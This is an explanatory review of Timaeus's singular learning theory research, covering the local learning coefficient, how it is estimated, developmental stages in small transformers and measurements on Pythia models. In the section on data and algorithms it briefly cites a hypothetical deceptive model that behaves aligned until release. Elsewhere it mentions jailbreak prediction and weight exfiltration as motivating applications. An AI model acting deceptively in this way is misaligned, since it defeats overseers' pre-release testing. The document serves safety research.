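# "Timaeus in 2024": the review, its research plans for 2025 and what came of them

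## What the review said and the theory behind it

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2000. It deals with models in which many different settings of the parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, give the same function. Neural networks are models of this kind. A large one has billions of parameters, and it is often possible to change many of them together without altering any output. Timaeus is a nonprofit that began work in October 2023 to find out whether SLT can help make AI systems safe. On 20 February 2025, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Daniel Murfet published "Timaeus in 2024", which reviews the organisation's first full year and sets out its plans for 2025.

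### Claims and deadlines

"Timaeus in 2024" claimed three successes for the year. First, experiments on small models had confirmed basic predictions of SLT: networks learn in stages, the stages correspond to particular patterns in the training data, and researchers can find the stages by measuring geometry around the parameters during training. Second, the measuring tools now worked on models with billions of parameters. Third, the group had a clearer route from this research to safety. The review added that confirming the theory did not settle whether the tools would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether the understanding gained would improve safety.

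This was much more than the group could report a year earlier. In February 2024, Timaeus listed two main uncertainties: whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at a useful scale, and whether structure in networks forms in distinct transitions. It aimed to analyse GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by the end of that year. The organisation had also grown from four people with $145,000 at the start to eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025, and it expected to reach twelve people.

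The plans for 2025 came with dates, some firmer than others.

| Plan | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Theory papers on smooth Turing machines and exponential families | "Over the next few months" |
| Tools working on models of tens, possibly hundreds, of billions of parameters | During 2025 |
| "Singular psychometrics", with the UK AI Security Institute | April 2025 |
| Weight exfiltration, with the same institute | April 2025 |
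| Susceptibilities | About April 2025 |
| New methods of circuit discovery | During 2025 |
| Safety improvements demonstrated on frontier models | Within 6 to 12 months |

Smooth Turing machines are idealised computers whose programs can vary continuously, and exponential families are a standard class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve. Both are simple enough to analyse exactly. In the most ambitious case, Timaeus expected to read features of a program, such as recursion and error correction, directly off the geometry of the loss. The two projects with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, were more practical. Singular psychometrics was meant to distinguish test scores that a model earns by memorising from scores that reflect generalisation. The other project was meant to determine how far a model's parameters can be compressed, which matters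 if a thief tries to copy them. Susceptibilities measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data, and circuit discovery means finding the parts of a network that carry out a task together.

The safety improvements are the hardest item to check because "Timaeus in 2024" gives no measure of success for them. It mentions only possible applications, such as predicting how easily users could jailbreak a model or remove its safeguards by further training.

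### From data to algorithms

All of these plans are based on one view of how training works, which Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues set out the same month in a position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025). They start by observing that developers align AI systems mostly by choosing training data, whether they fine-tune a model on examples of good conduct or train it on human ratings of its answers. Developers never write the model's internal algorithms and have to hope that the data will produce the right ones.

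The "S4 correspondence" divides this process into four kinds of structure, each of which helps to determine the next:

- The training data contain statistical patterns, for instance pairs of words that often occur together.
- Data and network architecture together fix the loss landscape, which is the loss (the model's prediction error) as a function of all the parameters.
- The shape of that landscape, along with the optimizer that adjusts the parameters step by step, governs the learning dynamics, the path the parameters take during training.
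- The path ends at some particular setting, and with it come the internal algorithms, which govern how the model treats inputs unlike any it met in training.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing the finished model is not enough, because two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their outputs in different ways, and so can behave differently later. In a September talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves just like an aligned one until after its release. Researchers hope to infer algorithms from geometry, which Timaeus calls "reading", and to choose data that will produce the algorithms they want, which it calls "writing".

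The position paper also addresses the objection that this work is unnecessary because machine learning has come this far with almost no theory. It compares machine learning to the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The analogy is weaker than it looks. In Hoogland's own account, a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, and a parliamentary committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Those were empirical fixes, and the theory came decades later. The paper also considers the objection that networks may be too complicated to understand at all, and concedes that the degree of understanding safety requires could be out of reach.

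### The local learning coefficient

To use the loss landscape as a link in the chain, researchers need some way to describe its shape in numbers. Most of Timaeus's work relies on one such number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by a volume. Start from parameters at the bottom of a valley in the landscape and pick a small tolerance ε. Then take the volume V(ε) of all nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks like a power of ε, and the power is the LLC:

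V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

(In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side. It does not affect λ.)

As a first example, suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the area from about 0.031 to about 0.00031. Both fall 100-fold, so λ = 1.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss (u + v)² as an example. This loss depends only on the sum, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The settings with loss below ε now form a strip along the line u = −v, with a width proportional to √ε. Inside a circle of radius 1, the strip's area is about 0.28 at ε = 0.01 and 0.028 at ε = 0.0001. The same 100-fold cut in ε removes only nine tenths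 of the area, so λ = 1/2.

So a low λ means that many nearby settings are almost as good as the trained ones. If a model has d parameters and the loss rises like a parabola in every direction, then λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss stays constant contributes zero instead of 1/2, and one in which it rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4. Hoogland gives the example of a "dead" neuron, which outputs zero whatever its input. Its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the loss, because they are always multiplied by zero. In this case, the geometry directly reflects the fact that the algorithm doesn't use the neuron.

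Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerance is halved. This is one bit for the disc and half a bit for the strip.

Older measures of how flat a valley is use curvature, and they work poorly for neural networks. At the origin, the function u²v⁴ has no curvature in any direction, but its λ is 1/4. Curvature also changes when someone rescales a network's weights without changing the function it computes, whereas Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables.

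The LLC, however, measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, which need not match how complex the task itself is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1. It outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so by this measure the lookup table is less complex. They built the example partly in response to Joar Skalse, a critic of SLT, who had argued that a bias toward low λ cannot by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions. They accept that explaining it this way would be circular. They suspect, but have not proved, that the two kinds of complexity are closer in realistic networks, because the parameters there act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs.

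### Estimating it

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues sample instead. They define a probability distribution over parameter settings w near the trained ones, w*, with density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the average loss on the training data. This is the local posterior. It gives more weight to settings with low loss and to settings close to w*. The estimate of the LLC is then

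λ̂ = nβ · (average loss over the local posterior − loss at the trained parameters)

Ji and colleagues compare the procedure to dropping marbles near a valley's lowest point and recording how high each one stops. The marbles' average height is greater in a valley with many steep sides.

The number of training examples is n, and β is an inverse temperature. A larger nβ concentrates the distribution at low loss, which keeps the samples nearer the valley floor. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following earlier work by Watanabe. With a million examples, β is about 0.07 and nβ about 72,000. If γ is very small, the calculation for the two toy losses can be done by hand. For u² + v², each parameter has variance 1/(2nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1. For (u + v)², only one direction contributes, so the result is 1/2.

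The localization strength γ acts like a spring that pulls the samples back toward w*. Without it, they would drift along the free directions and out of the valley. The working rule in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) is to set γ so that the samples cover the whole valley without reaching neighbouring ones. If the spring is too strong, the estimate comes out too low. Ji and colleagues give a formula for parabolic losses that shows the size of this error. For u² + v² with nβ = 100, the estimate is 0.995 when γ = 1 but only 0.5 when γ = 200, because the spring then holds the samples in place as strongly as the loss does.

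To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). As in ordinary training, each step uses a small batch of data to compute the direction in which the loss falls, and moves the parameters a little that way. The algorithm then adds the pull back toward w* and some random noise, which keeps the parameters moving around the valley. Once the loss levels off, the researchers discard the earlier losses and average the ones that follow. Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as a training step.

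The step size matters most in practice. If it is too small, the sampler never explores the valley and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the estimate comes out too high or the sampler diverges. Estimates can also be negative when the sampler reaches a point with lower loss than the starting point.

The theory also has gaps. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the spring version recovers the true LLC for suitable γ, and they say it is unclear whether one of SLT's technical assumptions holds for real data. Their estimates agreed well with the exact values known for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network. Nobody knows the true values for other networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models, taken with the same settings, rather than trusting any single figure.

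### When a simple solution gives way

The LLC matters to Timaeus's argument because of a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts that probability, as data arrive, toward settings that fit well. The result is the posterior. For any region of parameter space, the free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total weight the region receives, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Watanabe showed that for large n, up to smaller terms,

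F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L and λ are the loss and the learning coefficient at the best point in the region. Loss counts in proportion to the number of examples. Complexity counts only in proportion to its logarithm, which means that it can decide the matter early on and must lose out eventually.

In an invented example, a simple solution has loss 0.51 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has loss 0.50 and λ = 20.

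| Examples n | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 638 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,184 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,230 | Complex |

The switch comes when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 10/0.01 = 1,000, so the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. It is quite abrupt. The difference between two free energies is the logarithm of the odds, so at 10,000 examples a gap of only 8 makes the complex solution more than two thousand times as likely as the simple one.

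Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a worrying conclusion from this. Suppose the developers want the complex solution, and the simple one is a shortcut that agrees with it on most training examples. A learner with too little data will favour the shortcut, even if the wanted behaviour fits the data better than anything else. The researchers argue that human values are complex in this sense and the shortcuts simpler, but they do not measure this.

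The theorem concerns Bayesian learners, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path and does not weigh up regions. Hoogland acknowledges this difference. He explained in his talk that the method is to model training as an idealised Bayesian process, derive predictions, and then check whether they hold in real networks. One prediction is that a network should move from simpler to more complex solutions during training, with the number of steps playing roughly the role of n in the theorem. The 2024 experiments on small models tested for this progression.

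The same gap led Timaeus to change its terminology. In SLT, a phase transition is a sudden shift of probability from one region to another, and Timaeus at first used the term for changes in real training runs too. By February 2024 it had found transitions that fitted the Bayesian picture but were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it switched to "developmental stages", a term from biology.

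### From Timaeus to Resolution

On 10 June 2026, in *Sequent*, Geoffrey Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a new nonprofit that brought Timaeus's researchers together with members of AISI's alignment team. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. The founders include Hoogland, van Wingerden, Murfet, Marco Cozzi of Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI. Two weeks later the founders discovered that a formal verification startup had taken the name Sequent about a month before them, and they renamed the nonprofit Resolution. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, the theorem in algebraic geometry on which Watanabe's theory rests.

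In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). By comparison, Timaeus had budgeted about $2.5 million for 2025, though Resolution's programme covers far more than SLT.

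The founders' reasons for merging partly reflect how they now saw the earlier work. They believe that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years and that the largely empirical methods of the AI companies will not give good grounds for confidence in advance. In Resolution's judgement, nonprofits working on alignment theory had not changed how anyone trains frontier models. The founders wanted to automate much of their research with AI, which takes engineers and a great deal of computing. They also thought a large organisation could better afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their strongest models. They said they preferred to pursue several approaches at once because they knew of none that was highly likely to succeed.

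SLT is one of those approaches, and the founders describe it as incomplete by itself. It "might give us the knobs", meaning the points in training at which to intervene, but it cannot determine what behaviour to aim for. For that they look to scalable oversight, the study of how people can judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, for instance by having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Even with scalable oversight, a training signal that is sound in theory may still teach a network an unintended shortcut. In the founders' view, the role of learning theory is to predict which shortcuts a network will learn.

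## Experiments on small models during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the predicted move from simple to complex solutions in a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their model is tiny, with about 3 million parameters. It has two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and nothing else between input and output. They trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training.

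### Five stages in a language model

Hoogland and colleagues placed the boundaries between stages at plateaus, the points where the LLC curve goes flat, because in the Bayesian picture probability stays concentrated around one solution for a while before it shifts to the next. They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked the checkpoints where the slope was zero or very close to it. The procedure then runs without human judgement, although the result depends on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the definition of "very close". It gave four boundaries, and so five stages. To test whether the stages were meaningful, the researchers compared them with measures of behaviour and structure that do not use the LLC.

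| Stage | Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form in the first layer |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer |
| LM5 | 17,000 to the end | The researchers found no significant change |

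At the end of LM1, the model's loss is within 0.3 nats of the lowest that bigram frequencies allow. It can complete "about" after "ab". In LM2 it learns longer sequences such as "L-in-ux", which require information about each token's position. Zeroing out the positional parameters hardly changed the loss before the boundary between LM1 and LM2, but raised it afterwards.

During LM3 and LM4, the model develops the two halves of an induction circuit. A previous-token head lets each position record the token just before it. An induction head can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. During these stages, the model gets better at completing "D-urs-ley" on the opening page of the first Harry Potter novel after the name has appeared once.

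None of the four boundaries shows clearly in the language model's loss curve, which is the best argument for measuring the LLC. In a second model, a 50,000-parameter transformer trained on regression problems, two of its four boundaries show in the loss, and measures of curvature missed three of the four. The stages also recurred when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. All five language-model runs went through LM1 to LM4, and in three the last stage split further.

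Still, this evidence concerns only timing. The heads of the future induction circuit begin to work together in LM2, before any change in outputs or attention patterns, so a boundary between stages does not mark when the circuit starts to form. The researchers leave it to future work to show that changes in geometry cause changes in structure. A later version of the paper replaces "Drives" in the title with "and".

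The LLC also falls at times, which the usual account of Bayesian transitions does not cover. It falls in LM3 and falls strikingly in the regression model between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many weights in the final layers go to zero. The theory permits such simplification, because a lower λ at equal loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* reports a similar fall in a one-layer model with two heads that learns to sort ten numbers. The heads at first cover overlapping ranges of numbers, and the LLC drops as they divide the range between them. This happens even without weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights that people often credit with simplifying networks.

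### The complexity of single attention heads

The LLC of a whole model cannot show which part of it has changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore defined a version for parts, and applied it to the same kind of two-layer model. Divide the parameters into those of one component, v, and all the rest, u. Hold u at its trained values u* and let only v vary around v*. Choose a set of data, which need not be the training data, and let L′ be the loss on it. Then V(ε) is the volume of all nearby v for which

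|L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*)| < ε

and the refined LLC is, as before, the power of ε at which this volume shrinks. To refine by component, the researchers let the sampler move only one head's parameters. To refine by data, they feed it batches of, say, computer code. They can do both at once.

The refined LLCs of a model's parts do not have to add up to the LLC of the whole. In the earlier toy loss (u + v)², freezing either parameter leaves a parabola in the other, so each alone has an LLC of 1/2. The two together also have an LLC of 1/2.

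Wang and colleagues first sorted the model's 16 heads by behaviour. Some attend to the previous token, some attend to the current one, and some perform induction. The rest are multigram heads, which help to predict common groups of tokens that may have gaps between them. The researchers then plotted each head's refined LLC over training and gave the curves to a standard clustering algorithm, which produced clusters that matched these types. At the end of training, the second-layer heads with high refined LLCs had memorized more multigrams, while those with low ones performed tasks that can be described briefly, such as induction or closing a bracket. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a description length. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Daniel Filan recorded in late 2024, Hoogland said that other techniques could probably sort the heads too.

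Changing the data gave a result that was harder to get by other means. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so induction heads should matter more there than in ordinary text, and heads that have memorized prose should matter less. Both expectations held on code from GitHub. The model's two induction heads had almost identical values on the general training data, but on code one had a much higher value than the other. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

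The same method led them to a new circuit. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams, and used its outputs as the data for the refined LLC. From LM3 onward the values fell in the multigram heads of the first layer while they were still rising in the second. The first layer seemed to be forgetting simple multigrams. The researchers guessed that its heads were turning to a supporting role and passing information to the second layer, which could then handle more complex patterns. They checked this in three ways:

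- They disabled heads at different times. One first-layer head affected an assortment of multigrams at step 8,500, but by step 50,000 it mainly affected closing brackets, like a particular head in the second layer.
- They cut the connection from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head and left everything else intact. Late in training, this damaged predictions for nested brackets, where the model must close a quotation mark before a parenthesis. For plain parentheses the effect was small by then.
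- They measured how strongly second-layer heads read from the directions that first-layer heads write to. For pairs of multigram heads, this coupling grew during LM4.

The refined LLC provided a clue to the circuit, which established methods then confirmed. Hoogland told Filan that the circuit was "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but said his group did not yet fully understand the model. Wang and colleagues trust only the order of the LLC estimates, not the individual values.

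### Ridge regression before memorization

The free-energy rule, F ≈ nL + λ log n, is more informative when researchers know which two solutions compete. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. The model reads a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y) and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Each sequence has a hidden "task", a list t of eight numbers, and y is the dot product of t and x plus noise. The researchers trained models on data with only M different tasks, for M from 1 to 32,768, and one model with an endless supply of new tasks.

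There are two good ways to make these predictions. One is to memorize the M tasks. For each task m, let S be the sum of its squared errors on the pairs so far. The model gives the task a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and averages the tasks with these weights. No other method has a lower expected loss on the training distribution. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates t from the current sequence alone:

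t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds the inputs so far, Y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't depend on the training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

The finished models behaved like memorizers when M was 128 or less and like ridge regression when M was 362 or more, with intermediate results at two values in between. For models with M from 16 to 128, loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as the models specialized in the training tasks. Carroll and colleagues also plotted the path of each model's predictions over training and found that these paths bent further toward ridge regression as M increased.

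Their explanation compares the two solutions under the free-energy rule.

| Number of tasks | Memorizing, compared with ridge regression | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorizing |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge regression first, then memorizing |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | To ridge regression, with no departure before training ends |

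More tasks delay the switch because they shrink the gap in loss and widen the gap in complexity. In the invented example from the first section, the complex solution took over at about 9,100 examples. Halving the gap in loss and doubling the gap in λ would move that point to about 43,000.

Other researchers had already reported the detour, so the test of the explanation was whether the measurements matched it. As the explanation requires, the loss gap shrank as M grew, and the LLC of the memorizing models rose with M, passing that of ridge regression at about the point where the detours begin. But Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only for fully trained models. They took the value for ridge regression from models with large M that had ended training there, not from models in the middle of a detour. The estimates for memorizing models also stopped rising above M = 32, which surprised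 the researchers and may mean that these models memorize incompletely.

The theory and the experiments disagree more at high M. According to the theory, models must eventually switch from ridge regression to memorizing, which always has a lower loss, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may be too small, may need more training, or may have lost some of their ability to change. The discrepancy could also come from a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. They could not decide among these explanations.

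In this case the simpler solution is the one that generalizes, and further training destroys it. This complicates the worry that networks will learn simple shortcuts instead of the complex behaviour their developers want.

### Programs as points in a landscape

In all these experiments the link between geometry and algorithm is empirical. The review had promised a theory of the link for simple computers within a few months, and *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) provided it in April. The paper studies Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from a written copy of that machine's rules. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread the copy with some small probability. Programs are normally discrete, but these probabilities can vary continuously, so each program becomes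 a point in a smooth space. On this space they define a function H, the squared probability of a wrong answer averaged over inputs. H is zero at every correct program, and its learning coefficient there equals that of the actual loss.

Number the possible misreadings 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂, w₃. For each misreading i and input x, let gᵢ(x) count the places in the run where that error alone would flip the answer. Murfet and Troiani prove that at a correct program

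½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)

If a misreading never flips an answer by itself, the landscape has no curvature in that direction. Suppose a program classifies its input and then runs one of two separate subroutines. Errors in the two subroutines never matter for the same input, so their product is always zero, and the program's branching appears as a block of zeros in the table of second derivatives. A more general theorem expresses all higher derivatives in terms of counts of combined errors.

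Error correction also leaves a trace. If d kinds of misreading are possible and the program still answers correctly after any C of them, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

Murfet and Troiani work through the example of a machine that accepts strings of As and Bs containing at least one A. It has 30 possible misreadings. On the six strings of one or two letters, run for two steps, 24 of these misreadings never change the answer when they occur alone. H has curvature in only four of the 30 directions. If only those 24 misreadings can occur, then d = 24 and C = 1, and the bound is 6. Without error correction, the bound would be 12.

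Without this restriction, a misreading in the last step can flip the answer with no step left to repair it, so the bound does not apply to the LLC in the full space. The bound also supports inference only from program to geometry. A low λ does not show that a program corrects errors, since unused rules would lower it too. Timaeus had hoped, at best, to identify features such as error correction from the geometry, which would require the reverse inference.

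This setting is far from transformers. Murfet and Troiani know their machine's rules in advance and run it for a fixed number of steps on a finite set of inputs. They do not study how gradient descent would find such a program. There is also no accepted definition of a program's "internal structure" to prove theorems about, so they argue partly from examples. The theory does establish that two programs with identical outputs can have different geometry. When their learning coefficients differ, a Bayesian learner with enough data will favour the program with the lower one.

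### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on learning theory, considers developmental interpretability one of the most interesting research agendas in her field. But she objects that ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, and that SLT needs to be extended to gradient descent or some other feasible algorithm. She thinks it also needs to explain what distinguishes transformers from other models with the same kind of degeneracy.

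The experiments answer this only in part. The 3-million-parameter model did learn simple patterns before complex ones, and the ordering of the LLCs in the regression study matched the Bayesian rule, but the models that stayed with ridge regression did not follow the rule fully. The measurements also lack a full justification, because the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues get stable estimates there if they make the pull toward the current parameters strong enough, but they cannot explain why the method works. Carroll and colleagues write of an "as-yet-unknown principle" that would govern gradient descent as the free-energy rule governs Bayesian learning.

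Kosoy also thinks the agenda focuses too much on phase transitions. SLT might explain why networks generalize whether or not they learn in jumps, and she would prioritize that question. Timaeus had moved partly in this direction by changing its terminology, and it expected enough structure to form in developmental stages for the approach to be useful, but not all of it. This claim is more defensible but also harder to refute, because a stage can be slow and almost any uneven curve has plateaus. The evidence therefore depends mostly on the independent measures of behaviour.

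A test posted on an online forum in 2026 used a toy network that compresses several features, most of them inactive at any moment, into two dimensions. Timaeus had cited earlier work on the same kind of network as evidence that the local learning coefficient (LLC) detects transitions. The textbook transition is a plateau followed by a jump in the effective number of dimensions the weights use, from about 1.81 to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed showed it. Where a clean jump occurred, the LLC was higher there than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The author then changed the data so that the network kept just two features and had no transition to make. The LLC still drifted, about three times as much as in the standard setting.

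This result counts against treating any movement of the LLC as a sign that a circuit has formed, but much less against the language-model results, because the test concerns one very small network and one kind of event. It also compares total drift between two settings with different data, where the loss may be on a different scale. Hoogland and colleagues instead looked for plateaus within a run and checked them against behaviour. Their first four stages appeared in all five of their runs, though five is a small number. Wang and colleagues worked out the multigram circuit mainly in a single model, with some analysis of other seeds.

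## Measurements on large pretrained models

Timaeus claimed that local learning coefficient (LLC) estimation now worked on models with billions of parameters, whereas the models in the previous section had at most about 3 million. To support the claim, it described three engineering problems it had overcome, but it did not name the large models or give their LLCs.

### Memory, samples and settings

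Sampling from the local posterior takes more memory than training. Timaeus's solution was to spread the data and the model over many processors, as developers already do in training. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

Timaeus found that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the model. Even for a distribution over billions of parameters, a few hundred draws from a handful of separate runs, or chains, often give consistent results. This is because the LLC estimate needs only the average of one number, the loss, which can settle long before the sampler has explored most of the valley. Consistent results can still be inaccurate, since all the chains may have missed the same regions.

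The sampler adds two settings to those of ordinary training, the amount of noise and the strength of the pull toward the trained parameters. Trying every combination takes too much compute for a large model. Timaeus borrowed a solution from RMSProp, a training method that gives each parameter its own step size. For parameter i, the sampler keeps a running average vᵢ of the squared gradient and uses a step size proportional to 1/√vᵢ. If the loss is typically 100 times steeper along one parameter than along another, a single step size must be small enough for the steep one, so the sampler hardly moves along the other. With RMSProp, the shallow parameter gets a step size 100 times larger and correspondingly more noise.

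Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) published settings for models of this size in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 training checkpoints per model. For models of a billion parameters or more, they ran four chains of 100 steps each, which fits the claim about a few hundred draws. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on one H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, covering all 154 checkpoints would take more than three weeks on one chip.

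### Testing samplers on known answers

Nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, so researchers have to check their estimates indirectly. They can test whether the estimate responds to changes in training as a measure of complexity should, or compare it with another quantity that should rise and fall with the LLC. They can also test the sampler on simpler models whose LLC mathematicians have worked out.

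Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a benchmark of this last kind from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. The output depends only on the product of the matrices, and many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the parameters can change in many directions without changing the loss. The researchers compared five samplers on networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

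Each sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but with plain stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), many chains diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, one using RMSProp and one based on the similar method Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the networks correctly by complexity. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to many times d/2, the theoretical maximum for a model with d parameters, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually. Obvious failures are much safer on a language model, because there is no known true value to check the estimates against.

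The benchmark also showed that the samplers' biases depend on the kind of minimum. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima, where the LLC is lowest, but was accurate at more typical ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at the typical minima. The researchers could compute true values there only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. So part of any change in an estimate during training could come from the sampler.

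There is no theoretical guarantee that SGLD converges here. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails when N is greater than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of short, local runs as an open problem.

### Weak patterns drop out

Estimates of the LLC depend on the inverse temperature β, although the true LLC does not. Theory recommends a value that puts nβ in the tens of thousands for a million examples, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates for Pythia with it and used nβ = 30 instead.

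In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) break the data distribution into patterns of different strengths, called modes. They prove that temperature acts as a "resolution dial" that sets how strong a mode must be to affect the estimate. Weaker modes have no effect, so in practice the estimate describes a simplified version of the data.

The formula of Ji and colleagues for parabolic losses gives a sense of the size of the effect. A direction in which the second derivative is μ contributes

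½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the pull toward the trained parameters. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300. With nβ = 30, a direction with μ = 10 contributes 0.25, half of its full share, and one with μ = 0.1 contributes only 0.005. This may be part of the reason why their estimates came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they list as unrealistic. They compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, and they assume that the distortion does not affect these comparisons.

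### Compression and stolen weights

*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) funded, is the published result of the weight exfiltration project. It appeared in October 2025, six months after the deadline.

In the theoretical part, a sender wants to transmit n data points and first sends a model that the receiver can use to decode them. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code for which the total message is about λ log n longer than it would be with the best possible code, where λ is the learning coefficient.

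They then give a less formal argument about quantization, the practice of storing each parameter as one of a small number of allowed values. With d parameters and a spacing of h between values, each cell of the grid has volume h^d. The region where the loss rises by less than ε has a volume of about ε^λ. If the cell has to fit into this region, the number of bits needed per parameter is about

b* ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

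With a tolerance of 1/16, the logarithm is 4. A model with no free directions has λ = d/2 and so needs 2 bits per parameter, while one with λ = d/8 needs half a bit. The argument compares only volumes, and a cell of the right volume can still have the wrong shape to fit. Researchers also can't use the formula to predict actual file sizes yet, because an estimate of λ in the hundreds, divided by 6.9 billion parameters, gives practically zero bits per parameter. They can test whether the two quantities rise together.

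Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5, a tolerance they chose because the curves bend there. This tolerance is generous, since in the usual units a rise of 0.5 means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 39%. The number of values needed rose with the estimated LLC, and straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

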